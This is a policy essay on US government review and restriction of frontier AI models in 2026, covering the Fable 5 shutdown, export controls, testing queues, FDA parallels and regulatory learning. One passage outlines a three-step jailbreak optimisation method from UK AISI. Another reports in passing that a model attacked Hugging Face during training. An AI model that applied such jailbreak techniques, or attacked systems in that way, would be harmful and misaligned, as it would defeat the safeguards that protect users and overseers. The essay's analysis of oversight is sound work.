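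Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is unclear whether those rules cover a chatbot. A Harvard Law Review analysis pointed out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

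Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak gave an attacker very little help. Older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could have repeated the comparison in an afternoon.

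But officials had some reason to doubt Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic had disclosed this at launch.

Talks at the Commerce Department began on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to:

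- look for security risks proactively;
- coordinate with the government on future models;
- report malicious activity;
- keep Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI believed this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to take the model away from everyone while Anthropic improved them.

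According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The administration could fairly call the terms a success, since it got more cooperation than the voluntary order had called for. But Anthropic had already been working with officials for ten weeks, and might have agreed to most of the terms without a shutdown.

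### The hold on GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

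There was no directive this time, and the framework that the June order called for was still unfinished, so the hold depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later.

This negotiation went much better than the Fable 5 shutdown. No hospital or software company lost a tool it was already using, and OpenAI knew before launch what officials wanted. But nobody outside the talks knows what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet or how officials picked the partners. The practice also continued after the clearance. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

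### What went wrong in June

The administration defends the shutdown on the grounds that Anthropic had said for two months that a model of this class was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A trusted company then reported a way past those safeguards, and Anthropic would not take the model down. An official who did nothing and turned out to be wrong would have borne serious responsibility.

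In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, treats it as settled that the government, not companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous. But he calls the current rules "wholly inadequate". Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* quotes Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council, calling the deemed-export controls "just absurd".

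Froman also lists rival explanations people gave for the ban: the jailbreak, the Pentagon feud, and Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. If the last one is right, the new classifier had little to do with the real complaint.

The Atlantic Council argues in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that the failure was procedural and that using the wrong tool made it worse. Export controls on AI normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but Commerce cut off a whole class of users. The think tank wants public criteria for restricting a model that people already use, and wants restrictions to require a written finding from CAISI. It concedes that Fable 5 might still have gone offline under these rules, but says Anthropic could have appealed and Congress would have seen the evidence within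 two days.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, also blames the lack of a process. Martijn Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, is most bothered that the case began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which no one independently checked. The competitor, Amazon, also had something to lose from the shutdown because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Still, no company's chief executive should be able to start a worldwide recall with a phone call.

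Dean Ball puts more weight on broken trust. He writes in Hyperdimensional that Anthropic had every reason, on paper, to think it could release Fable 5, because the government's testing scheme was voluntary and did not exist yet. But he thinks it was naive to rely on that while fighting the Pentagon in court, and that in practice every frontier developer now needs explicit government approval. He wants the company and the government to make a deal now, and Congress to pass a law later. One of his readers objected that Anthropic had already briefed the NSA and the Pentagon, and asked what else it was supposed to have done, a good question that Ball's essay doesn't really answer.

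Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes the changes in policy to the government's incompatible aims. The government wants to keep China away from the best models, but it is unsure what those models can do and distrusts the partners it needs. On this reading, the policy would have kept changing even without the quarrel.

A comparison with OpenAI supports Ball. In April, according to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak is more serious than the kind Amazon seems to have found, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, yet OpenAI faced no export controls. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before anyone could use it. A grudge against Anthropic also doesn't explain why the administration restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks after it restricted Anthropic's.

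Procedure probably matters more than trust, because it lets two parties who dislike each other do business. Anyone following even a crude procedure in June would have first asked whether older models could do the same thing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, so the two sides were close on the principle.

### Steps between a patch and a ban

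Rasser proposes a ladder of responses, so that officials have options between doing nothing and switching a model off:

| What the review finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Patch it and monitor |
| A moderate increase in what a misuser can do | Conditions on use, narrower access, more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory fixes |
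| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

A new agency built on CAISI would run the process under a statute. For an urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even for a model its developer spent months probing, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against measurements it already had from a compulsory review before release.

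If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding belonged at the lowest severity level. But the two sides disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was, and having a scale doesn't settle which level applies. CNAS proposes a severity scale much like the one that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, but would also consider whether a jailbreak keeps working through long autonomous tasks. On either scale, the most important question in June was how dangerous the unlocked material was.

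The 72 hours are also a problem if the threat is real, since attackers could use the model throughout. Fable 5 already redirects suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a partial fix, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to redirect every request involving computer code over the weekend. Programmers would have complained, but people drafting letters or summarising medical papers would not have noticed a difference.

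### British testers wait their turn

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until Americans had reviewed them. It wanted US systems to be secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a blunter justification in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

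On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). A month later UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

If Britain tests a model late, its hospitals and banks could learn what the model can do on the same day as the people who want to attack them. No British law entitles UK AISI to an unreleased model, so Britain could do little about the request except object. The European Union is better placed because its AI Office has the legal power to examine a model on sale in Europe, regardless of what the US government prefers.

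The United States would lose some of the best testing available. In February UK AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which CNAS describes as the strongest so far against models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. An ordinary attacker learns nothing from a refusal, because a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. UK AISI's method gets around this in three steps:

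1. Take a large batch of forbidden requests and scramble the text until some of them slip through. The share that gets through is a score.
2. Add a passage of attack text, and keep altering it to raise the score while reducing the scrambling.
3. Stop when no scrambling is left. The attack text now works on ordinary, readable requests, often including ones outside the original batch.

CAISI has far less money than UK AISI and has often worked with it. NIST says the two jointly ran the 2025 tests that led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their security. If American testers had to finish before British ones could start, either the launch would be delayed or the British would run out of time. The two could instead test at the same time and report any dangerous finding to CAISI and CISA first. That would give Washington the head start it said it wanted while still making use of its most capable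 ally's help.

### Allies who depend on American models

The June directive applied the same rule to all foreign people and organisations, whether a British hospital or a Chinese intelligence officer. Early that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. ENISA lost access within days. When Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June, it approved access only for American organisations.

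Allies get some protection even without access to the model, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, European users are protected once they install the update. But no American partner will scan software that a Belgian water company wrote for its own pumps. ENISA, or someone it trusts, would need access to the model to do that.

The shutdown of Fable 5 caused a different kind of trouble because people had already built the model into their work. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using it at the time. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers and hesitate before using American models in critical operations. It calls the shutdown a gift to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models no US authority can recall. Froman sees foreign governments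 facing the same dilemma, with a choice between American models that might be withdrawn and mostly Chinese ones that are slightly less advanced and carry their own risks.

The attempts at reassurance have been modest. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as Americans, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to bring back Glasswing's international partners. The G7 countries have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models, though Chatham House warns that it would deepen fears of a gap between members and everyone else. The October reversal on British testing also helped. But a foreign hospital still doesn't know what will happen the next time someone finds a jailbreak.

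Rasser suggests that allies recognise one another's security reviews, then agree on common tests, and much later align their export controls. He would start with an existing network of testing bodies from ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. He admits that allies are hedging against American technology because they find American export decisions unpredictable, so they may want to see a reliable process before they join one. Washington might achieve more at first with a smaller promise, such as guaranteeing that named hospitals, power companies and cybersecurity agencies in allied countries will keep access during an emergency review, or get two weeks' notice before they lose it.

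### Why a developer might stop talking

The Atlantic Council warns that companies may share less with CAISI if what they share can get their models restricted. A simple repeated game shows how that could happen.

Suppose a developer finds a serious weakness in a model and can either report it or keep quiet. If it reports the weakness, officials usually ask for a repair that costs $2 million, but sometimes they shut the model down, which costs $100 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that they find out anyway, and then they always shut the model down. Silence therefore costs $10 million on average. If *p* is the chance that officials shut down a model whose developer came forward, reporting costs, in millions of dollars,

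2(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 2 + 98*p*

Reporting is cheaper than silence as long as *p* is below about 8%.

Nobody publishes *p*, so developers have to estimate it from past cases. Suppose they have seen 20 reports, one of which led to a shutdown. They estimate *p* at 5%, which puts the expected cost of reporting at $6.9 million, and they keep reporting. If officials then shut down another model after its developer files a report, the estimate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, and the expected cost rises to $11.3 million, so developers stop reporting.

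Four mild responses in a row would bring the rate down to 2 in 25, or 8%, and reporting would be worthwhile again. But officials can't respond mildly if nobody reports anything, so the silence could last for years after they had decided to be reasonable.

Developers withhold reports when they don't know whether honesty will help them. Harsh punishment alone doesn't cause this, because if officials shut down only the developers who hid something, all developers would report, even with $100 million at stake. But an official may be tempted to shut down a model even when its developer reported honestly, because the official gets credit for acting firmly right away, while a successor has to deal with the loss of later reports.

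The June case fits the game imperfectly, because Amazon reported the jailbreak and Anthropic did not. A developer might reasonably conclude that somebody else will find its mistakes and that it should report them first. If the chance of discovery were 30% instead of 10%, the expected cost of silence would be $30 million, and reporting would cost less even after the second shutdown. This reasoning applies to a model on sale, because outsiders can attack it. But the government most needs to hear about a weakness before release, when hardly anyone outside the company can find it.

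Companies have promised to share more information with officials since June. Anthropic offered to share its intelligence on attackers before publishing it, and three developers later told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpected progress in code-breaking. This is some evidence against the pessimistic version of the game, although a weakness that a company hid would not appear in the public record.

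Officials could make it safer for developers to report weaknesses by publishing a rule that any developer who reports one, with a plan to fix it, can keep its model running during the review under the mildest adequate restriction. The Atlantic Council also recommends against basing review thresholds on what companies volunteer. Better government testers and protection for employees who report dangers would make it riskier for developers not to report weaknesses.

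If developers had already stopped reporting weaknesses, the government could try to restart reporting by inviting each company to disclose one old weakness that it has already repaired. It would then respond exactly as the rule promises. In the hypothetical example, four such reports would be enough to make honest reporting worthwhile again.

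## Whether government review slows the industry

Even a developer that trusts officials to treat it fairly loses something by submitting a model for review. The debate in Washington has mostly been about how many days the review takes, but developers also lose money when they can't predict the wait and when their staff have to prepare the submission. Meanwhile, users go without the model's benefits.

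### Four costs

A government review reduces a developer's sales only if it delays the launch. If officials test a model while the developer is still running its own tests, the review may add no time. If a model sells for 12 months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day delay is about 8% of that period and a 90-day delay is about 25%. The developer loses a smaller share of its sales than this because customers keep paying for its older model. A fixed delay also doesn't make launches less frequent, so a company that releases a model every three months and waits 30 days for each review still releases four a year.

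Uncertainty about the length of a review can hurt a developer more than the wait itself. Suppose one developer always waits 30 days, while another is equally likely to wait 10 days or 50. The average is the same, but the second developer can't plan. If it reserves computing power for day 10 and clearance comes on day 50, it pays for 40 idle days. If it prepares for day 50, it gains nothing from an earlier clearance. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether the scheme was really voluntary. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, also sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered or for agreeing on the trusted partners.

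Compliance work includes building versions of the model without safeguards, moving them securely, negotiating confidentiality terms and answering testers' questions. If 20 employees spent three weeks on this, at an assumed full cost of $1 million a year each, it would cost about $1.2 million. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, which is about $1.2 million every ten minutes. A startup with $5 million in annual revenue would spend nearly a quarter of it on the same work. Few startups will reach the threshold, but any that do may start with less information, because the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

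The benefits that users miss during a review are the easiest loss to overlook, because users take no part in it. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day window could delay access to new capabilities for companies that build on frontier models. A month's delay does little harm to a law firm waiting for a better drafting tool, but it may do much more to a hospital whose software supplier finds a serious flaw later as a result.

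### How 90 days became 30

The May draft of the order let developers give the government access to a model for "up to 90 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes this wording and notes that both the draft and the signed order ruled out compulsory licensing. Opponents therefore did not win that promise between the two versions.

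Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that David Sacks hated the draft too. Accounts differ on who else persuaded him. Axios reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Musk said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor reported that the objectors found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council, whose director had suggested FDA-style approval only two weeks earlier.

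Several companies objected to the length of the review window, not to having one. AI companies and Sacks warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. BGR noted that some in the industry wanted 14 days. Axios' source said a long government preview might also prevent a company from sharing its model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

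Executives at several of the largest developers also told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the order. They met at the White House on 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. By WIRED's account, Trump decided that the industry would accept 30 days and gave his approval that night.

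Sacks welcomed the shorter window. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won on that point but lost overall, because the rest of the order was practically the same.

Thirty days was therefore a compromise between 14 and 90. None of these accounts describes anyone working out how long a good test takes. UK AISI needed four days to run GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network, which suggests that 30 days is enough for a team that has already built its tests and has no other work. A team with a backlog of models may need longer.

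### A queue for the testers

In a hypothetical example, one team of testers takes half a month on average to review a model, and developers submit an average of one model a month. The team is busy only half the time, but models sometimes wait because submissions arrive irregularly and some reviews run long. The mean time from submission to result is one month, half of it spent waiting.

Now suppose developers submit 1.8 models a month. The team can still keep up, but it is busy 90% of the time and has little slack to clear a backlog. The mean time rises to five months. For a single team, the formula is

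*W = 1 / (μ − λ)*

where *W* is the mean time from submission to result in months, *μ* is the number of models a team can review in a month and *λ* is the number submitted. That gives 1 / (2 − 1) = 1 month for the first case and 1 / (2 − 1.8) = 5 months for the second. If submissions reached two a month, the queue would grow without limit.

With two teams sharing one queue, the formula becomes

*W = 1 / [μ(1 − ρ²)]*, where *ρ = λ / 2μ*

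is the share of time that each team is busy. At 1.8 submissions a month, *ρ* is 0.45 and *W* is 0.63 months, or about 19 days.

| Teams | Submissions a month | Share of time busy | Mean time to result | Chance of taking over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 month | 37% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 90% | 5 months | 82% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 45% | 19 days | 20% |

The formulas assume that submissions arrive at random and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones). They also assume that testers take models in order, that either team can review any model, and that the system has run long enough for average waits to stabilize. Launches tend to cluster because developers respond to one another's releases, which would lengthen waits. But review times probably vary less than the formulas assume, and that would shorten waits. If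 every review took exactly half a month, the five-month figure would fall to 2.75 months.

A shorter legal limit would not shorten the wait. With one team and 1.8 submissions a month, more than four in five reviews would still be unfinished after a month, whether the limit was 90 days or 30. Under a 30-day limit, officials would have to cut those tests short or ask developers to wait longer. Adding a second team would cut the average wait by more than four months. Reviewing fewer models would also help. Sacks wanted the order to exempt routine updates, and if that removed a third of submissions, the average wait with one team would drop from five months to about five weeks.

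CAISI's budget might pay for one review team. If that team did 15 reviews a year, it would be busy for 45 weeks, and the mean time to a result would be about 22 weeks under the assumptions above. A second team, which the House science committee's bill would roughly pay for, would cut that to less than four weeks. A fee of about $670,000 per review would raise the same amount of money. Staffing can therefore matter more than the legal time limit, and a second team would cost very little by the standards of the companies waiting for results.

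### What drug review shows about fees and deadlines

In 1992, Congress tried to speed up drug reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target times for its decisions, at first 12 months for most standard applications and six months for urgent ones. It could still refuse a drug, and a drug was not approved automatically if the agency missed its target.

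Drug reviews became much faster after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Congress's General Accounting Office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Approval times were already falling before the act, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of the fees. Ernst Berndt and colleagues accounted for the earlier trend in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005) and still attributed most of the improvement to the act.

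The effects of the fees and the deadlines are harder to separate because both were introduced together. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues looked at reviews from before and after the act and found that the number of FDA staff mattered more to approval times than who paid them. That fits the queueing example. It also suggests that a government worried about a testing centre relying on developers' money could get much the same speed by paying for the staff itself.

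The gain to patients seems to have been large. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost 56,000 at most. The estimate of life-years saved was converted from economic value, so it is only as reliable as that conversion. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of the benefits forgone when an AI model is delayed.

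The deadlines may have had a cost of their own. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after the act, FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the target dates. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted the problems that appeared once patients were taking them:

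| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. The interval would run from 2.6% to 36%. It is this wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so a few more or fewer would change the result a lot.

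Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues found the pattern again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which also counted safety alerts.

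The studies are observational, so the deadlines may not be the cause. Difficult drugs may take reviewers right up to the deadline, and they might have caused trouble however long the review lasted. But then drugs approved after the deadline should be at least as troublesome, and the 2008 study included those in its comparison group. The act also had little visible effect on safety overall. The auditors found that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before it were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after. I think the speed-up is well established and the deadlines likely caused harm, but the size of that harm is very uncertain.

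A deadline for AI reviews could cause the same bunching, especially if the testers are overloaded. A team that reaches day 29 with two tests unfinished will be tempted to call the model safe enough. Officials could reduce the temptation by allowing one short extension, with written reasons. Mistaken approvals of closed models are easier to reverse than mistaken drug approvals, because the developer can switch off the model the same day. But a developer can't switch off an open-weight model after releasing it, or undo an attack that has already happened.

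### How long a delay can help

Holding back a model protects people only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, most likely an open-weight model from China. Estimates of how long that takes vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, while Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May. For hacking, which matters most here, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, close to UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

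Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap may be growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that it could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better one's outputs).

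*How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and those companies sometimes run the models badly.

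The government's review window takes up part of this time because it comes before the trusted partners get the model. Suppose a developer has a model ready for its partners, and a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model after one of the lags above. The table shows how many days the partners would have to find and fix flaws.

| Lag | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
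| 93 days (Raschka, general ability) | 79 | 63 | 3 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability) | 108 | 92 | 32 |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI, hacking) | 184 | 168 | 108 |

These figures assume that the agencies use the whole window and that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the release. A rival that relies on distillation would have to wait for the public launch, so a delay would hold it back too. The lags are measured from public release, but partners usually get a model earlier, so partners would have somewhat longer.

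Even so, the draft's 90 days could have used up most of the benefit of a controlled release. With a 93-day lag, defenders would have had three days. The signed order would leave them 63, which is still less than the 90 days software maintainers usually get to fix a reported flaw. The agencies could avoid much of the loss by letting a few partners start work on the first day of the government's tests. The order allows this because it specifies "up to 30 days" rather than a fixed number.

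The benefit of delaying a public launch depends on how well the model's safeguards work. Delay would gain nothing if they worked perfectly, because the developer could sell the protected model immediately while its partners used the unprotected one. If they failed on the first day, each day of delay would keep the model from attackers for another day, until the open-weight equivalent arrived. Fable 5's safeguards were somewhere in between, so a test of the safeguards is more useful to an official setting a launch date than another test of the model's hacking ability.

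Some people want much longer delays, to allow more time for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks developers could coordinate this without giving up the American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, that the lead over China is far shorter, and that the United States would probably need an international agreement. Given the lags above, Lifland is right that one country can't gain many years by itself.

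A release delay is a poor tool for that purpose anyway, because the developer can keep using the model to build the next one. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how various delays would affect AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delay one large training run by six weeks while other research continues | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later |
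| Bar each new model from AI research for 14 days | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| Bar each new model from AI research for 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

These are medians of very wide forecasts, and Lifland thinks the first is a little too low. But they suggest that opponents of review overstate the danger to America's lead. The June order doesn't restrict what developers do with a model internally, so a 30-day review should set their research back by far less than 30 days.

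### What the figures since June can show

The industry has clearly kept advancing. OpenAI got clearance for GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and four months later British testers were comparing GPT-6 Astra with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's $65 billion revenue figure came seven weeks after the 18-day shutdown ended. Kahn argues against Sacks's view of regulation by pointing to other industries that thrive under safety rules, and this evidence is consistent with his argument.

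But they are too coarse to show the effect of a delay of a few weeks. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and the company lost all of that for 18 days, the loss would be about $640 million, only 1% of $65 billion. Anthropic's revenue could rise or fall by that much for many other reasons.

Measures of ability have the same problem. Since September 2024, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a month's delay would make a difference of just over one point. The 90% confidence interval for a single model can be much wider, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it runs from 142.6 to 147.3. Investment figures would respond even more slowly, because companies commit to data centres years before they open.

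Developers have also been delaying their own models, which makes it hard to tell which delays the government caused. Kahn's August newsletter mentions a two-week training pause at OpenAI after its model attacked Hugging Face. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its classifiers weren't yet good enough (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders can't always tell which stage was delayed. Johnson describes Anthropic's latest six-week delay as affecting a release, while Lifland describes it as affecting a training run.

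Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company that chooses to delay a release by six weeks may lose nothing from a 30-day government review during that time, but a rival ready to launch immediately would lose the full 30 days.

The administration could measure how much review delays releases by recording when each model was ready, when the developer submitted it, when officials answered, and when partners and the public got access. Suppose the gap between readiness and public release grew from 40 days to 60 for covered models after June, and from 20 to 25 for other models. The extra 15 days for covered models would be a reasonable first estimate of the delay from review, though some of it might come from safety work those models needed anyway. No such records are public,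 and because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models have been through it.

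## Whether such institutions adapt or harden

A government that kept such records could use them to improve its reviews. People who want to start now are counting on this, and admit that the first reviews will be poor. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who don't want to wait for Congress, concede that neither the government nor private testers are ready to evaluate models at scale, but argue that good legislation takes preparation. Opponents of starting now doubt that an agency that starts badly will get better.

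### The argument and who rejects it

The case for starting now runs like this:

1. Early reviews will be crude.
2. Doing them will teach officials about the models, train staff and build trust with developers.
3. Officials can and will use what they learn to change the rules.
4. So a government should start with an imperfect institution instead of waiting until it can design a good one.

Few people deny that early reviews will be crude, and Lyons worries that a crude certificate of safety would give false comfort. The economist James Broughel accepts that officials will learn but doubts that learning will change their decisions. Legal scholars who think American rulemaking has become "ossified" doubt that agencies can change their rules quickly. Dean Ball fears that a regulator with the power to restrict models would have a reason to hoard them, and thinks this problem gets worse with time.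 Sacks would rather leave the learning to courts, which would decide case by case what counts as carelessness.

How fast an agency learns can matter more than how well it starts. In a hypothetical example, one agency opens now and gets 20% of its decisions wrong, while another spends four years on its design and opens getting 10% wrong. If the early agency removes a quarter of its remaining errors each year, its error rate will be about 6% when the other opens, but if it learns nothing, the rate will still be 20%. To match the later agency's 10% by then, it would have to remove about 16% of its remaining errors each year.

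This reasoning also assumes that people can survive the early mistakes. Trial and error therefore suits closed models much better than open-weight ones, which nobody can recall after release.

### Whether regulators harden with age

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account of hardening in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. He studied seven federal commissions, including those for railways, radio and airlines, and described a life cycle. Public anger about an abuse builds until Congress creates a commission. The young commission regulates the industry energetically but has little experience. Then the public loses interest, and the commission starts to rely on precedent and on good relations with the companies. In old age it mostly protects the industry's status quo.

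For about four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Bernstein's seven cases, let no new airline onto the main national routes, much as he would have expected. But in the late 1970s its own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped persuade Congress to deregulate air travel, and the board closed at the end of 1984. An old agency can therefore change course, but this one took about 40 years. Bernstein's worry about good relations between regulators and industry may apply to AI sooner, because a handful of large developers helped design the American framework before any reviews began.

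McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, blamed procedure more than age for making rulemaking rigid. American agencies make most important regulations by publishing a proposal, inviting comments, and then issuing a final rule that explains their reasons. McGarity argued that this process had accumulated so many extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that agencies were looking for ways around it that involved the public less.

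Many legal scholars accepted this, but few had tested it. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification supposedly began.

| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
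| Final within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Final within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. It had become slower, but fewer than 1% of its rules took five years or more. The longer documents suggest that some of the extra time went into explaining decisions and answering comments. In a typical final rule from 1959, the department said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without listing them.

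Other studies also found little ossification. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that extra procedures may have sped rules up, at least at first. A study of 150 environmental rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. The legal scholar William Jordan followed 61 cases in which a federal appeals court sent rules back to the agency. In all but five, the agency saved at least part of its policy.

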